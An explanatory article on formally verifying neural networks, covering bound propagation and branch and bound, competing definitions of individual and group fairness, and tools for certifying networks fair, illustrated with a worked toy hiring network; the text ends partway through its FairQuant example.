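# Proving neural networks fair and formally explaining their predictions

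## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation the requirement covers, including those nobody has tested. Engineers have long applied it to hardware, security protocols and software. More recently, researchers have adapted it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training rather than rules written by a programmer.

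Most research on verifying neural networks is about whether slightly altering an input, such as by making a faint change to an image, can change the network's answer. The same tools can also prove that a network scoring job or loan applicants gives the same decision whatever the applicant's sex or race. And they can prove that certain facts about an applicant were enough to settle the outcome, so an explanation based on those facts holds without exception. Both uses rest on a few ideas about what a network computes and how a program can reason about many inputs at once.

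### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network turns a list of numbers, the input, into an output by passing them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up (often with a constant) and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function that matters most in verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when the sum is 0 or more and inactive when the sum is negative. Without a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, the whole network would be one linear formula.

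Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, a paper on proving fairness, illustrate their method with a toy network for hiring. Its inputs are an interview score x1 from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex x2 (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience x3 from 0 to 5. Two hidden neurons feed one output:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.2x3)

h2 = ReLU(−0.2x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.4x3)

o = 0.2h1 − h2

The network accepts an applicant if its output is above 0. For a man with a score of 4 and five years of experience, h1 is 8 + 0.5 + 6 = 14.5 and h2 is −0.8 + 0.7 + 2 = 1.9, so the output is 2.9 − 1.9 = 1.0 and the network accepts him. There are 60 possible applicants. The weights make an odd hiring policy, because each further year of experience lowers the output by 0.16 whenever h2 is active. Trained networks have similar oddities, and in a large one nobody can spot them by reading the weights.

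### The query

A verification query is the question of whether a network's output satisfies a property P for every input in a region R. For example, we can ask whether the hiring network accepts every man with an interview score of 4 or 5. Here R contains the inputs with x1 between 4 and 5, x2 equal to 1 and x3 between 0 and 5, and P is the condition o > 0.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a query. It ends with a proof, a counterexample (a concrete input in R whose output violates P) or no conclusion. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's overview of the field, *When to Trust AI*, names soundness and completeness as the essential properties of a verification algorithm. A sound verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw, because an incomplete verifier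 only leaves some questions open, while an unsound verifier's proofs can't be trusted. The field's annual competition therefore gives 10 points for a correct result, none for an inconclusive one and minus 150 for a wrong one, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

The example query covers only twelve men, so one could check it by running the network twelve times. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible applicants grows. Twenty features with ten possible values each give 10^20 different applicants, and a feature that can take any real value gives infinitely many. Testing can then cover only a sample, and failures may exist outside it. Searches that steer towards failures can also miss them. The 2026 competition included a set of queries named SoundnessBench, and in some of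 them the designers had planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. Someone who declared the network safe because those methods found nothing would have been wrong. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, conclude more generally that neither attacks nor tests can guarantee the absence of errors.

Researchers verify local robustness more often than any other property, according to *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026). A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if it assigns the same class as x to every input whose features each lie within ε of those of x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the concern with a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light, which a network classifies as green after a single pixel is turned green. A typical competition query asks whether the class of a small colour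 photograph can change when each of its 3,072 pixel values may move by up to 1/255. A proof applies only to that photograph and its close neighbours. Checking a sufficient explanation involves a similar query in which only some features may move, whereas checking fairness requires comparing two individuals.

Many things that people want from a network cannot be written as a query. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), give the example of an animal classifier. Verifying that it is correct would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Robustness can be formalised without one because it compares the network's answers only with one another. Bollig also counts fairness among the properties that can be formalised, taking it to mean that a network awards credit or jobs without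 using sensitive features.

### Exact answers, case by case

Once we fix which ReLUs are active, a network's output is a linear formula in its inputs. Finding the smallest value of a linear formula over a region with straight edges is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. So one way to answer a query exactly is to solve a linear programme for each possible combination of active and inactive ReLUs.

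For men with scores of 4 or 5, the sum inside h1 runs from 8.5 to 16.5, so h1 is always active. The sum inside h2 runs from −0.3 to 1.9, so h2 can be active or inactive. If h2 is inactive, the output is 0.2h1, which is at least 1.7. If h2 is active, the output is 0.6x1 − 0.16x3 − 0.6, which has a minimum of 1.0 at a score of 4 and five years of experience. The output is above 0 in both cases, which proves that the network accepts all of these men.

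Two kinds of general-purpose solver automate the procedure. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. The user supplies the network, the region R and the negation of P. A solution is then a counterexample, and the absence of any solution is a proof. Mixed-integer programming reaches the same end by giving each undecided ReLU a switch variable d that can only be 0 or 1. With z for the sum inside h2, the conditions for the example are:

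h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z, h2 ≤ 1.9d, h2 ≤ z + 0.3(1 − d)

The conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly because they force h2 to equal z when d is 1 and to equal 0 when d is 0. The constants 1.9 and 0.3 come from the limits on z. Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that the solver's speed depends largely on how tight such limits are.

Splitting into cases is difficult to scale because n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver specifically for ReLU networks that postpones splitting as long as possible. The solver lets tentative values violate some ReLUs, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits only on a ReLU that keeps needing repair. The team used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for instance that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough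 away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so a naive enumeration could involve about 2 × 10^90 cases. Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Some queries will be too hard for any exact method of this kind. Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the argument and repaired them, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so keeping a network shallow does not remove the difficulty. Their proof shows that the difficulty comes from the states of the ReLUs, because if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap, the time needed grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem.

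### Bounds instead of cases

Bound propagation avoids the enumeration by computing, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on the network's values that hold for every input in R. If the lower limit on the hiring network's output is above 0, the output is above 0 for every applicant in R.

The simplest limits are plain intervals. For men with scores of 4 or 5, h1 lies between 8.5 and 16.5 and h2 between 0 and 1.9. The output is therefore at least 0.2 × 8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2 and at most 0.2 × 16.5 − 0 = 3.3. The interval [−0.2, 3.3] contains both negative and positive values, so it neither proves nor disproves the property, even though the property is true. No applicant has an output of −0.2, because that figure combines the smallest h1, which requires a man with no experience, with the largest h2, which requires a man with five years of it.

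Symbolic bounds keep track of how h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. They express each limit as a linear formula in x1 and x3 and put in numbers only at the end. Since h1 is always active, its formula is exact: 2x1 + 0.5 + 1.2x3. The neuron h2 is harder because the sum z inside it can have either sign, and a ReLU with a bend in it has no single linear formula. The usual remedy is to enclose the bend between two straight lines. If z runs from l to u, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at those two ends:

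h2 ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

With l = −0.3 and u = 1.9 this gives h2 ≤ 0.864z + 0.259. Below the ReLU, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the best verifiers tune α to get the tightest result. Using the same slope as above gives h2 ≥ 0.864z. Replacing z by −0.2x1 + 0.7 + 0.4x3 and subtracting from 0.2h1 yields limits on the output:

0.573x1 − 0.105x3 − 0.764 ≤ o ≤ 0.573x1 − 0.105x3 − 0.505

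The left side is smallest, at 1.0, for a score of 4 and five years of experience. The right side is largest, at 2.36, for a score of 5 and no experience. Kim and colleagues report the same interval, [1.0, 2.36]. The whole interval is above 0, which proves acceptance without splitting into cases. The lower limit is exact, since the man with a score of 4 and five years of experience has an output of 1.0. The upper limit is slightly loose, because the highest output among the twelve men is 2.24.

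### Branch and bound

In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer, so the final bounds may lie on either side of the threshold even when the property holds. Bound propagation alone is therefore sound but incomplete. Branch and bound restores completeness by splitting a problem whenever the bounds fail to settle it, then bounding each part separately, because bounds are tighter over smaller regions.

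In the hiring example, one split is enough for a proof even with plain intervals. For men with up to 2.5 years of experience, h2 is at most 0.9, and the output is at least 0.2 × 8.5 − 0.9 = 0.8. For men with more experience than that, h1 is at least 11.5, and the output is at least 0.2 × 11.5 − 1.9 = 0.4, so both parts are proved. A verifier can instead split on the state of an undecided ReLU, as the case analysis of h2 did. The search ends when the bounds prove every part, or as soon as one part yields a counterexample. If the query had covered men with any score from 1 to 5, the man with a score of 1 and five years of experience would have been a counterexample, since his output is −0.8.

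*Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that after a split on a ReLU, ordinary bound propagation still treats each neuron separately and may get no benefit from knowing that one of them is active. β-CROWN incorporates that knowledge into the bounds through additional adjustable parameters. The parts of a split problem are independent, so a graphics processor can bound many of them at the same time.

Ladner and colleagues report that this combination again produced the best-performing tools in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

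These figures need some care because participants vote on which sets of queries count in the main track, and because difficulty depends on the size of the region as much as on the size of the network (some queries about the largest classifier let only a single pixel vary). One set of queries tests the robustness of two vision transformers, which are related to today's large language models. Because such models are hard to verify, the designers of the set kept both shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Even on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. On the worst of the six, it failed to finish about one query in seven. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) conclude in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that even theoretically complete modern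 verifiers are incomplete in practice, because they have to work with time limits.

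## Which ideas of fairness can be stated precisely enough to prove?

A verifier can prove that a network does not discriminate only if that requirement is written as a formula. Researchers have proposed several such formulas, and a network can satisfy one while badly violating another. Individual fairness compares the decisions that two people receive, while group fairness compares statistics, such as the acceptance rates of women and men.

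### Similar people, similar decisions

Much of the work on individual fairness goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who start from the principle that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. They turn it into an inequality that must hold for every two individuals x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Dwork and colleagues define fairness by a Lipschitz condition, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of individuals x and y. M(x) stands for the probabilities of the possible outcomes for x, D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and d is a distance between individuals. For a yes-or-no decision, with distances from 0 to 1, two people's chances of acceptance can differ by at most the distance between them. A fixed pass mark therefore breaks the condition unless everyone above the mark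 is at distance 1 from everyone below it. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by letting decisions be partly random.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance d one of the most challenging aspects of their approach, and they suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose one for public debate. The condition also doesn't ensure that decisions are useful, since a lottery with the same odds for everyone satisfies it.

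Benussi, Patane and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use a variant with two thresholds. With f for the network's numerical output, it must hold for every pair that:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

This requires the outputs for two people at most ε apart to differ by no more than δ, and does not directly limit the difference for people further apart. Benussi and colleagues learn the distance from data. Their simplest version gives each feature a weight and sets the weights of protected attributes to zero, so two people who differ only in sex are at distance 0.

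### When only the protected attribute differs

We can avoid choosing a distance by counting two people as similar only if they are identical in everything except protected attributes. If p stands for the protected attributes and u for all other features, the strict form of individual fairness is:

M(p, u) = M(p′, u) for all p, p′ and u

Under one definition, a network is fair if changing only an input's protected features never changes the decision. The network may use the unprotected features in any way. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, call a violation causal discrimination because anyone can test for it by running the program on an applicant, changing only the applicant's race, and seeing whether the decision changes. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, define causal fairness as the network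 leaving the protected inputs "unused". Other authors call the same property dependency fairness.

The hiring network's 60 possible applicants form 30 pairs, each a woman and a man with the same interview score and the same experience. The network accepts everyone with a score of 3 or more, where the lowest output is 0.4. All the differences lie in the two lowest scores:

| Years of experience | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
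|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1, woman | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Score 1, man | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.80 |
| Score 2, woman | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Score 2, man | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

Acceptance requires an output above 0, so the man with a score of 1 and no experience just misses it. The network makes the same decision for both applicants in 24 pairs. In the other 6, it accepts the woman and rejects the man. These are the pairs with a score of 1 and up to three years of experience, and those with a score of 2 and four or five years. At each level of experience from one year up, a man with a score of 2 gets the same output as a woman with a score of 1, so being male has the same effect as scoring one point lower in the interview.

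The network therefore fails the strict form. Galhotra and colleagues measure such a failure by the share of individuals whose decision would change with the protected attribute, which is 12 of 60 here, or 20%. If two applicants count as similar only when they differ in nothing but sex, the smallest δ for which the hiring network satisfies the two-threshold condition is 0.6. A difference of that size changes the decision only for applicants near the decision threshold, so δ does not measure how many decisions would change.

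A network that doesn't receive the applicant's sex automatically satisfies the strict form. Boetius and Leue (2023) therefore call the criterion overly simplistic in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, although they use it as an example. Urban and colleagues argue that deleting the attribute doesn't solve the problem. The network may infer it from a proxy such as a postcode, it may still be less accurate for a group with few training examples, and sometimes the designers want it to use the attribute, for instance to treat applicants above a certain age differently. Urban and colleagues' definition lets the user list a suspected proxy as a protected input, so that the proof covers it too.

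Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what the decision would have been if the person had belonged to a different group in the first place. They write A for the protected attribute, X for the other features and Ŷ for the prediction, and require for every outcome y and every alternative value a′:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means setting the attribute in a causal model and letting everything it influences change accordingly. This permits decisions based on anything the attribute does not influence and forbids the attribute from affecting the prediction through other features. The strict form instead holds all other features fixed.

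The two conditions can give different results for the same person. The hiring network accepts a woman with a score of 2 and three years of experience, and it accepts a man with the same record. Suppose that, according to the causal model, she would have had four years of experience as a man. The network would have rejected her as that man, so it violates Kusner's condition even though it treats her the same as the man with her record.

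The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone satisfies the strict form because it doesn't use race, but it violates counterfactual fairness because it overcharges that race. A linear model that also uses race can subtract the part of the colour preference that race explains, which satisfies counterfactual fairness but violates the strict form. A proof of counterfactual fairness would also hold only relative to a causal model, which someone has to supply separately from the network.

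### Tolerances and targets

The strict form misses discrimination between people who are almost but not exactly alike. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, a paper on a fairness verifier of that name, allow each unprotected feature i to differ by a small amount ε_i. The property holds if there is no pair x, x′ such that:

|x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every unprotected i, some protected attribute differs, and M(x) ≠ M(x′)

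This definition of fairness permits different decisions for two people only when they share all their protected attributes or differ by more than the tolerance in some other feature. For example, if the tolerance for age is five years, it forbids accepting a woman of 40 and rejecting an otherwise identical man of 43. Biswas and Rajan call this a relaxation, but it relaxes the definition of similarity, so the network must meet a stricter requirement.

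The relaxed property can be stronger than anyone wants. A network that accepts everyone with at least three years of experience, whatever their sex, passes the strict form. With a tolerance of one year it fails, because it accepts a woman with three years and rejects a man with two. We can link any two applicants with the same score through a chain that alternates between women and men and changes experience by at most a year at each step. Each step requires equal decisions, so the relaxed property can hold only if experience makes no difference. The two-threshold condition avoids this when it applies to a numerical output, because it permits small differences that can add up along the chain.

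Biswas and Rajan's targeted version goes the other way and checks only a chosen subpopulation, given by limits on the features:

l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every feature i

A definition of fairness can apply only to people within set limits, such as loan applicants who finished high school, work more than 50 hours a week and have a job in sales. It permits any unfairness outside those limits. The hiring network is fair for applicants with scores of 3 to 5, although it is unfair overall.

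### Groups and populations

Group fairness needs no notion of similar individuals. Its best-known form, demographic parity (or statistical parity), limits the difference between two acceptance rates:

|P(M = 1 | A = 0) − P(M = 1 | A = 1)| ≤ ε

Demographic parity requires the groups' acceptance rates to differ by at most ε, but it doesn't restrict which individuals are accepted within each group. The rates depend on who applies. If all 60 combinations of features are equally common among applicants, the hiring network accepts 28 of 30 women and 22 of 30 men, a gap of 20 percentage points.

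Equality of opportunity compares only those who deserve a favourable decision, such as borrowers who would repay. With Y = 1 for these people, it requires:

P(M = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(M = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equal opportunity allows overall acceptance rates to differ between groups, but requires that deserving applicants be rejected at the same rate in each group. Proving it requires a model of Y, whether an applicant is deserving, as well as a model of the applicants. Records of Y may be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol.

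Some of these goals are also incompatible. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, equal error rates and equally reliable positive predictions generally cannot both hold. In that case, proving that a network meets one goal can also prove that it fails the other.

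Distributional individual fairness combines individuals with populations. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) requires fairness on average, both in a known population P and in every population Q close to it. Written out, with f again for the numerical output:

average over x in Q of [the largest |f(x) − f(x′)| with d(x, x′) ≤ δ] ≤ ε, for every Q within distance γ of P

The distance between populations is a Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance individuals must move to turn one population into the other. A network can meet the definition and still be seriously unfair to a few people, as long as average unfairness stays low in every population that resembles the known one. The guarantee can therefore still hold after moderate changes in who applies.

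### Why one run cannot reveal unfairness

A local certificate covers one individual, and a global certificate covers everyone in the input domain. For the strict form, a local check barely needs a verifier, because it only requires running the network once for each value of the protected attribute and comparing the decisions. The check becomes harder when similarity includes a tolerance, because one person can then have infinitely many neighbours. Benussi and colleagues point out that the network may still be unfair to others, however many individuals are certified this way. In the hiring example, 48 of the 60 applicants would pass a local check.

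A robustness query over the whole input domain is unsuited to proving fairness globally, because it checks whether all inputs get the same class. A proof would show that the network accepts everyone or rejects everyone. For the hiring network, the verifier could return the rejected man with a score of 1 and five years of experience as a counterexample to "everyone is accepted". His rejection is not evidence of discrimination, since the network also rejects the woman with the same record.

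Covering a continuous domain with small robustness regions does not help either. Boetius and Leue observe that if every small ball of inputs must receive a single class, the network has to give the same class to all inputs. Otherwise we could move from an accepted applicant to a rejected one in small steps, and the decision would change at one of them.

All individual forms of global fairness are hyperproperties, which means they can be judged only by comparing several runs of the network. If the network rejects a man with a score of 2 and four years of experience, we can't call the rejection fair or unfair until we know what happens to the corresponding woman. Local robustness differs because a single run can violate it.

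In *CertiFair*, a paper on verifying and training fair networks, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) turn the hyperproperty into an ordinary query by placing two copies of the network side by side. This product network takes a pair of individuals as one long input. A layer with weight matrix W becomes a layer with two copies of W on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two networks do not interact. A final layer computes the absolute difference between the two decisions, which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. ReLUs can compute this because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

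For the hiring network, the product has six inputs and four hidden neurons. The region R consists of the pairs with

x1 = x1′, x3 = x3′, x2 = 0 and x2′ = 1

and the verifier looks for a pair in which one output is above 0 and the other is not. It could return the pair with a score of 2 and four years of experience, whose outputs are 0.56 and −0.04. If there were no such pair, the result would be a global proof of fairness.

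Biswas and Rajan's formula requires one output strictly below 0 and one strictly above it, so it would miss the hiring network's pair with a score of 1 and no experience, whose outputs are 0.4 and exactly 0. A verifier using the formula would still find the other five violations, but if this pair were the only one, it would wrongly declare the network fair.

The product network also doubles the number of ReLUs, which raises the worst-case number of cases from 2^n to 2^(2n). For a protected attribute with several values, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network per value. A small auxiliary network generates all versions of the same person, and another checks whether their classes agree. Existing verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can in principle handle the combined network without modification.

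### Individual or group fairness?

Benussi and colleagues describe group fairness as the more widely adopted of the two. However, averages can hide wrongs done to individuals. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of applicants of one race and to the wealthiest 30% of the other. The acceptance rates are equal, so the bank could be proved to satisfy demographic parity, although it plainly applies different rules to the two races. Dwork and colleagues describe a more malicious case, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a minority to justify rejecting that minority later.

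The case for group fairness is that a system can satisfy individual fairness and still exclude a whole group. Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery, which did not explicitly consider race but left out minority neighbourhoods. Changing only race would not have exposed the disparity, but comparing how often each group was offered the service could have. Dwork and colleagues concede that their Lipschitz condition can allow similar exclusion. If most members of a minority have low credit scores, and the distance treats people with low and high scores as very different, a lender may show everyone with a low score an advertisement designed to drive them away. This removes most of the minority and few others without breaking the condition. They also mention an argument for affirmative action, that such a distance may overlook potential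 people had no chance to develop.

How much the two ideas conflict depends on the population. Galhotra and colleagues prove that when every possible combination of features counts equally, the gap between groups never exceeds the share of individuals whose decision depends on the protected attribute. Under that assumption, a proof of the strict form also proves demographic parity, because it shows that this share is zero. In the hiring network, both figures are 20% because all six differences favour the woman. If three of them favoured the man, the gap would be zero but the share would still be 20%.

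Real applicants rarely fit the assumption. Suppose all the men who apply to the hiring network and 90% of the women have scores of at least 3, while the other 10% of the women have a score of 1 and five years of experience. The network accepts all the men and 90% of the women. It looks biased against women by the group statistic, although it doesn't prefer the man in any pair.

Dwork and colleagues show more generally that, under their condition, the gap between two groups cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance between them, measured with d. If that distance is small, individual fairness also ensures group fairness. If it is large, someone has to decide whether the differences between the groups justify treating them differently, which no verifier can do. Biswas and Rajan choose individual fairness for their verifier because it is a worst-case property, which suits a tool that searches for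 a single counterexample. That is a good technical reason, but it doesn't show that individual fairness matters more than group fairness to the people affected.

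## How can a network be proved fair for every possible individual?

To prove that a network satisfies strict individual fairness, a verifier must cover every pair of people who differ only in a protected attribute. The product network turns this into a single query. But over the whole input domain, that query usually ends with one unfair pair or a timeout, and neither result shows how the network treats everyone else. Most global methods therefore divide the domain into regions and prove as many of them fair as they can. On ordinary trained networks, these methods have certified from almost none to almost all of the domain, but very rarely all of it.

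### Working backwards from the decision

Urban and colleagues' tool Libra is the earliest of these methods. It uses abstract interpretation, which replaces a complicated set of values with a simpler shape that contains it, such as an interval. Libra first divides the ranges of the unprotected features into regions small enough that only a few ReLUs in each can be either active or inactive. It then works backwards through the network from each possible decision to find the inputs that could lead to it. Finally, it drops the protected attribute from these inputs and checks whether the sets for different decisions overlap. If they don't, changing only the protected attribute can't change the decision, so the region is fair.

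We can do the same by hand for the hiring network. Wherever h2 is active for both sexes, a woman's output is 0.6x1 − 0.16x3 and the output of a man with the same record is 0.6 lower. The network accepts the woman if her output is above 0, and it rejects the man if hers is at most 0.6. Both happen for the records in a strip:

0 < 0.6x1 − 0.16x3 ≤ 0.6

Five of the six unfair pairs lie in this strip. The sixth, with a score of 1 and no experience, belongs to a separate case because h2 is inactive for the woman.

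In a larger network the shapes are only approximate, and an overlap may contain no unfair pair. Xie, Zhang and colleagues point out in *DeepGemini* that Libra therefore cannot produce a concrete counterexample. According to Kim and colleagues, Libra's initial analysis also requires so much computation that a network with 20 hidden neurons takes several hours, even on multiple processors.

### Bounding the gap between two people

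Benussi and colleagues object that Libra gives no usable result if the user stops it early, and that it doesn't easily extend to people who are similar but not identical. Their own method computes the largest difference in output between any two similar people:

δ_max = the largest |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all pairs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε

If δ_max is no greater than the tolerated difference δ, the network satisfies the two-threshold condition everywhere.

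The method writes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer programme. ReLUs need only the switch variables described earlier. The sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that turns the final output into a probability, is harder to encode. A robustness verifier can leave it out because a higher output always means a higher probability, but a verifier that compares two people's probabilities has to include it, because the same difference in output changes the probability more near the middle of the curve. For example, outputs of 0 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.65, while outputs of 2 and 2.6 give 0.88 and 0.93. Benussi and colleagues cut the curve into pieces and enclose each piece between straight lines, with more pieces giving a tighter result but a larger programme.

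The solver gradually lowers an upper limit on the largest difference, and that limit is valid whenever the user stops. In their main tests, Benussi and colleagues gave the solver 180 seconds for networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons. They had removed the protected attributes before training, so the networks satisfied the strict form automatically. Their learned distances made the test harder, because those distances also reflect how other features relate to the protected ones. At ε = 0.25, the limit exceeded 0.5 for every model. A difference in probability of more than 0.5 puts two people on opposite sides of the usual threshold, so the method could not rule out opposite decisions for similar people.

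A limit on the gap doesn't determine whether the decisions differ, though. In the hiring network, a woman and a man who each have a score of 3 and five years of experience get outputs of 1.0 and 0.4, and the network accepts both. If their scores are 2 instead, the outputs are 0.4 and −0.2. The gap is still 0.6, but the network accepts only the woman.

### Searching for a pair with different decisions

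Khedr and Shoukry compare the decisions themselves by giving their product network to an existing verifier, PeregriNN. They first split the domain into one region for every combination of values of the categorical features, such as occupation and marital status. Numerical features can vary within a region. The certified share is the percentage of regions without a counterexample.

One of their experiments shows the value of a global search. They trained networks on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and counted people as similar even if their numerical features differed slightly. For one network, the verifier found no unfairness near any training example, so the network was 100% fair by the local measure. Only 65.98% of the regions passed the global check, because there were counterexamples far from the training data.

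The share depends heavily on how we draw the regions, since a single unfair pair disqualifies a whole region. If we divide the hiring network's domain by interview score, three of the five regions pass, or 60%, although the network treats 80% of the pairs equally. An ordinary network that Khedr and Shoukry trained on Adult scored only 1.77% on the strict form. It may have been unfair to a large part of the domain or had a few unfair pairs in nearly every region. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of categorical features, which Khedr and Shoukry acknowledge can become a bottleneck.

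### Making the network smaller

Biswas and Rajan built Fairify for already trained networks. It relies on the fact that many neurons in such networks are inactive throughout a small region and so contribute nothing to the decision there.

Fairify cuts any feature with a wide range into intervals of a fixed maximum size and treats every combination of intervals as a region. Within each region, it computes interval bounds for the sum inside every neuron. If the sum can't exceed 0, Fairify deletes the neuron. If the sum can't fall below 0, it replaces the ReLU with the plain sum. If the bounds establish neither, it uses an SMT solver to check that neuron alone, given only the bounds on the previous layer. The solver then searches the reduced network for an unfair pair.

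In the hiring network, for applicants with a score of 4 or 5 and no experience, the sum inside h2 is at most −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1, reached by a man with a score of 4. Fairify would therefore delete h2, which leaves o = 0.2h1. This is always positive, so the network accepts all of these applicants. The deletion changes no output in the region, so the proof also holds for the original network.

If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify prunes the network more aggressively. It runs the network on 1,000 simulated people and deletes neurons that never became active, provided their values were also small compared with those of other neurons. Some of these neurons might still affect the prediction for someone outside the sample, so a proof obtained this way covers only the pruned network. A bank that keeps the original network can't rely on it. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers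 could deploy the pruned version instead, and they saw no loss of accuracy.

They tested 25 networks, most of them from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models. The networks predict income from the Adult data, credit risk from the German Credit data, or whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. Without pruning, the solver settled one of the 25 within 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within 30 minutes each, and three more when given an hour and smaller regions. All 22 were unfair. The other three stayed undecided, so Fairify did not prove any of the networks fair as a whole.

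Two networks can both fail the strict form and still differ greatly. For one credit network, GC-4, Fairify proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found a counterexample in each of the other two. For another, GC-3, it proved six regions fair and found counterexamples in 195. A regulator would presumably want to distinguish between these cases.

### Measuring the fair part of the domain

Xie and colleagues address this with a fairness score, the fraction of the input space in which changing the protected attribute never changes the decision. Their tool DeepGemini also uses two copies of the network, but the copies share their unprotected inputs. For the hiring network, the combined input has four numbers instead of six: one score, one length of experience and two values for sex. This makes the query smaller, but it can't allow for small differences in the unprotected features.

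DeepGemini starts by sending the whole domain to an SMT-based verifier. If the verifier proves a region fair, the region's size counts towards the score. If the verifier finds an unfair pair or can't decide, DeepGemini halves the region along one unprotected feature and queues both halves. The score can only rise, so it is always a lower bound on the true fraction of the domain that is fair. Xie and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the feature to halve, including some based on which inputs or neurons influence the decision most. None was consistently best, and they recommend trying a random choice first.

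The DeepGemini paper compares the tool with Libra on networks of 50 to 250 hidden neurons, trained on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It reports that with half an hour per network, the average certified share was 51.48% for DeepGemini and 26.79% for Libra, which spent most of its time on its initial analysis.

Xie and colleagues also obtained some unqualified proofs by limiting their queries to part of the population. One query was whether age affects credit decisions for people with a house, and another was whether race affects predictions for women under 25. They trained 60 small networks on versions of the data that Urban and colleagues had altered to remove bias, and 60 on biased versions. DeepGemini proved fairness for the people in question in 43 of the networks trained on unbiased data and 6 of those trained on biased data. The other 17 networks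 trained on unbiased data turned out to be unfair, which suggests that networks still need to be checked after the data is cleaned. The largest of these networks had only 120 hidden neurons, yet on COMPAS a query about one of that size took more than three minutes on average.

### FairQuant on the hiring network

Kim and colleagues' tool FairQuant computes symbolic bounds on the network's output instead of using a solver. It does this twice for each region, once for each group. If both groups' outputs are certainly above 0, or both certainly below it, everyone in the region gets the same decision and the region is fair. If one group's outputs are certainly above 0 and the other's certainly below, every pair in the region is unfair. Otherwise, the region is undecided and FairQuant splits it.

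For the whole domain of the hiring network, the bounds are −0.20 to 2.64 for women and −0.80 to 2.37 for men. Both intervals contain 0, so FairQuant has to split the domain. To choose which feature to split on, it estimates how strongly each feature can affect the output and multiplies that estimate by the width of the feature's range. One point of interview score changes the output by at most 0.6, and the range is 4 points wide, which gives 2.4. One year of experience changes it by at most 0.24, and the range is 5 years wide, which gives 1.2. FairQuant therefore splits on the interview score.

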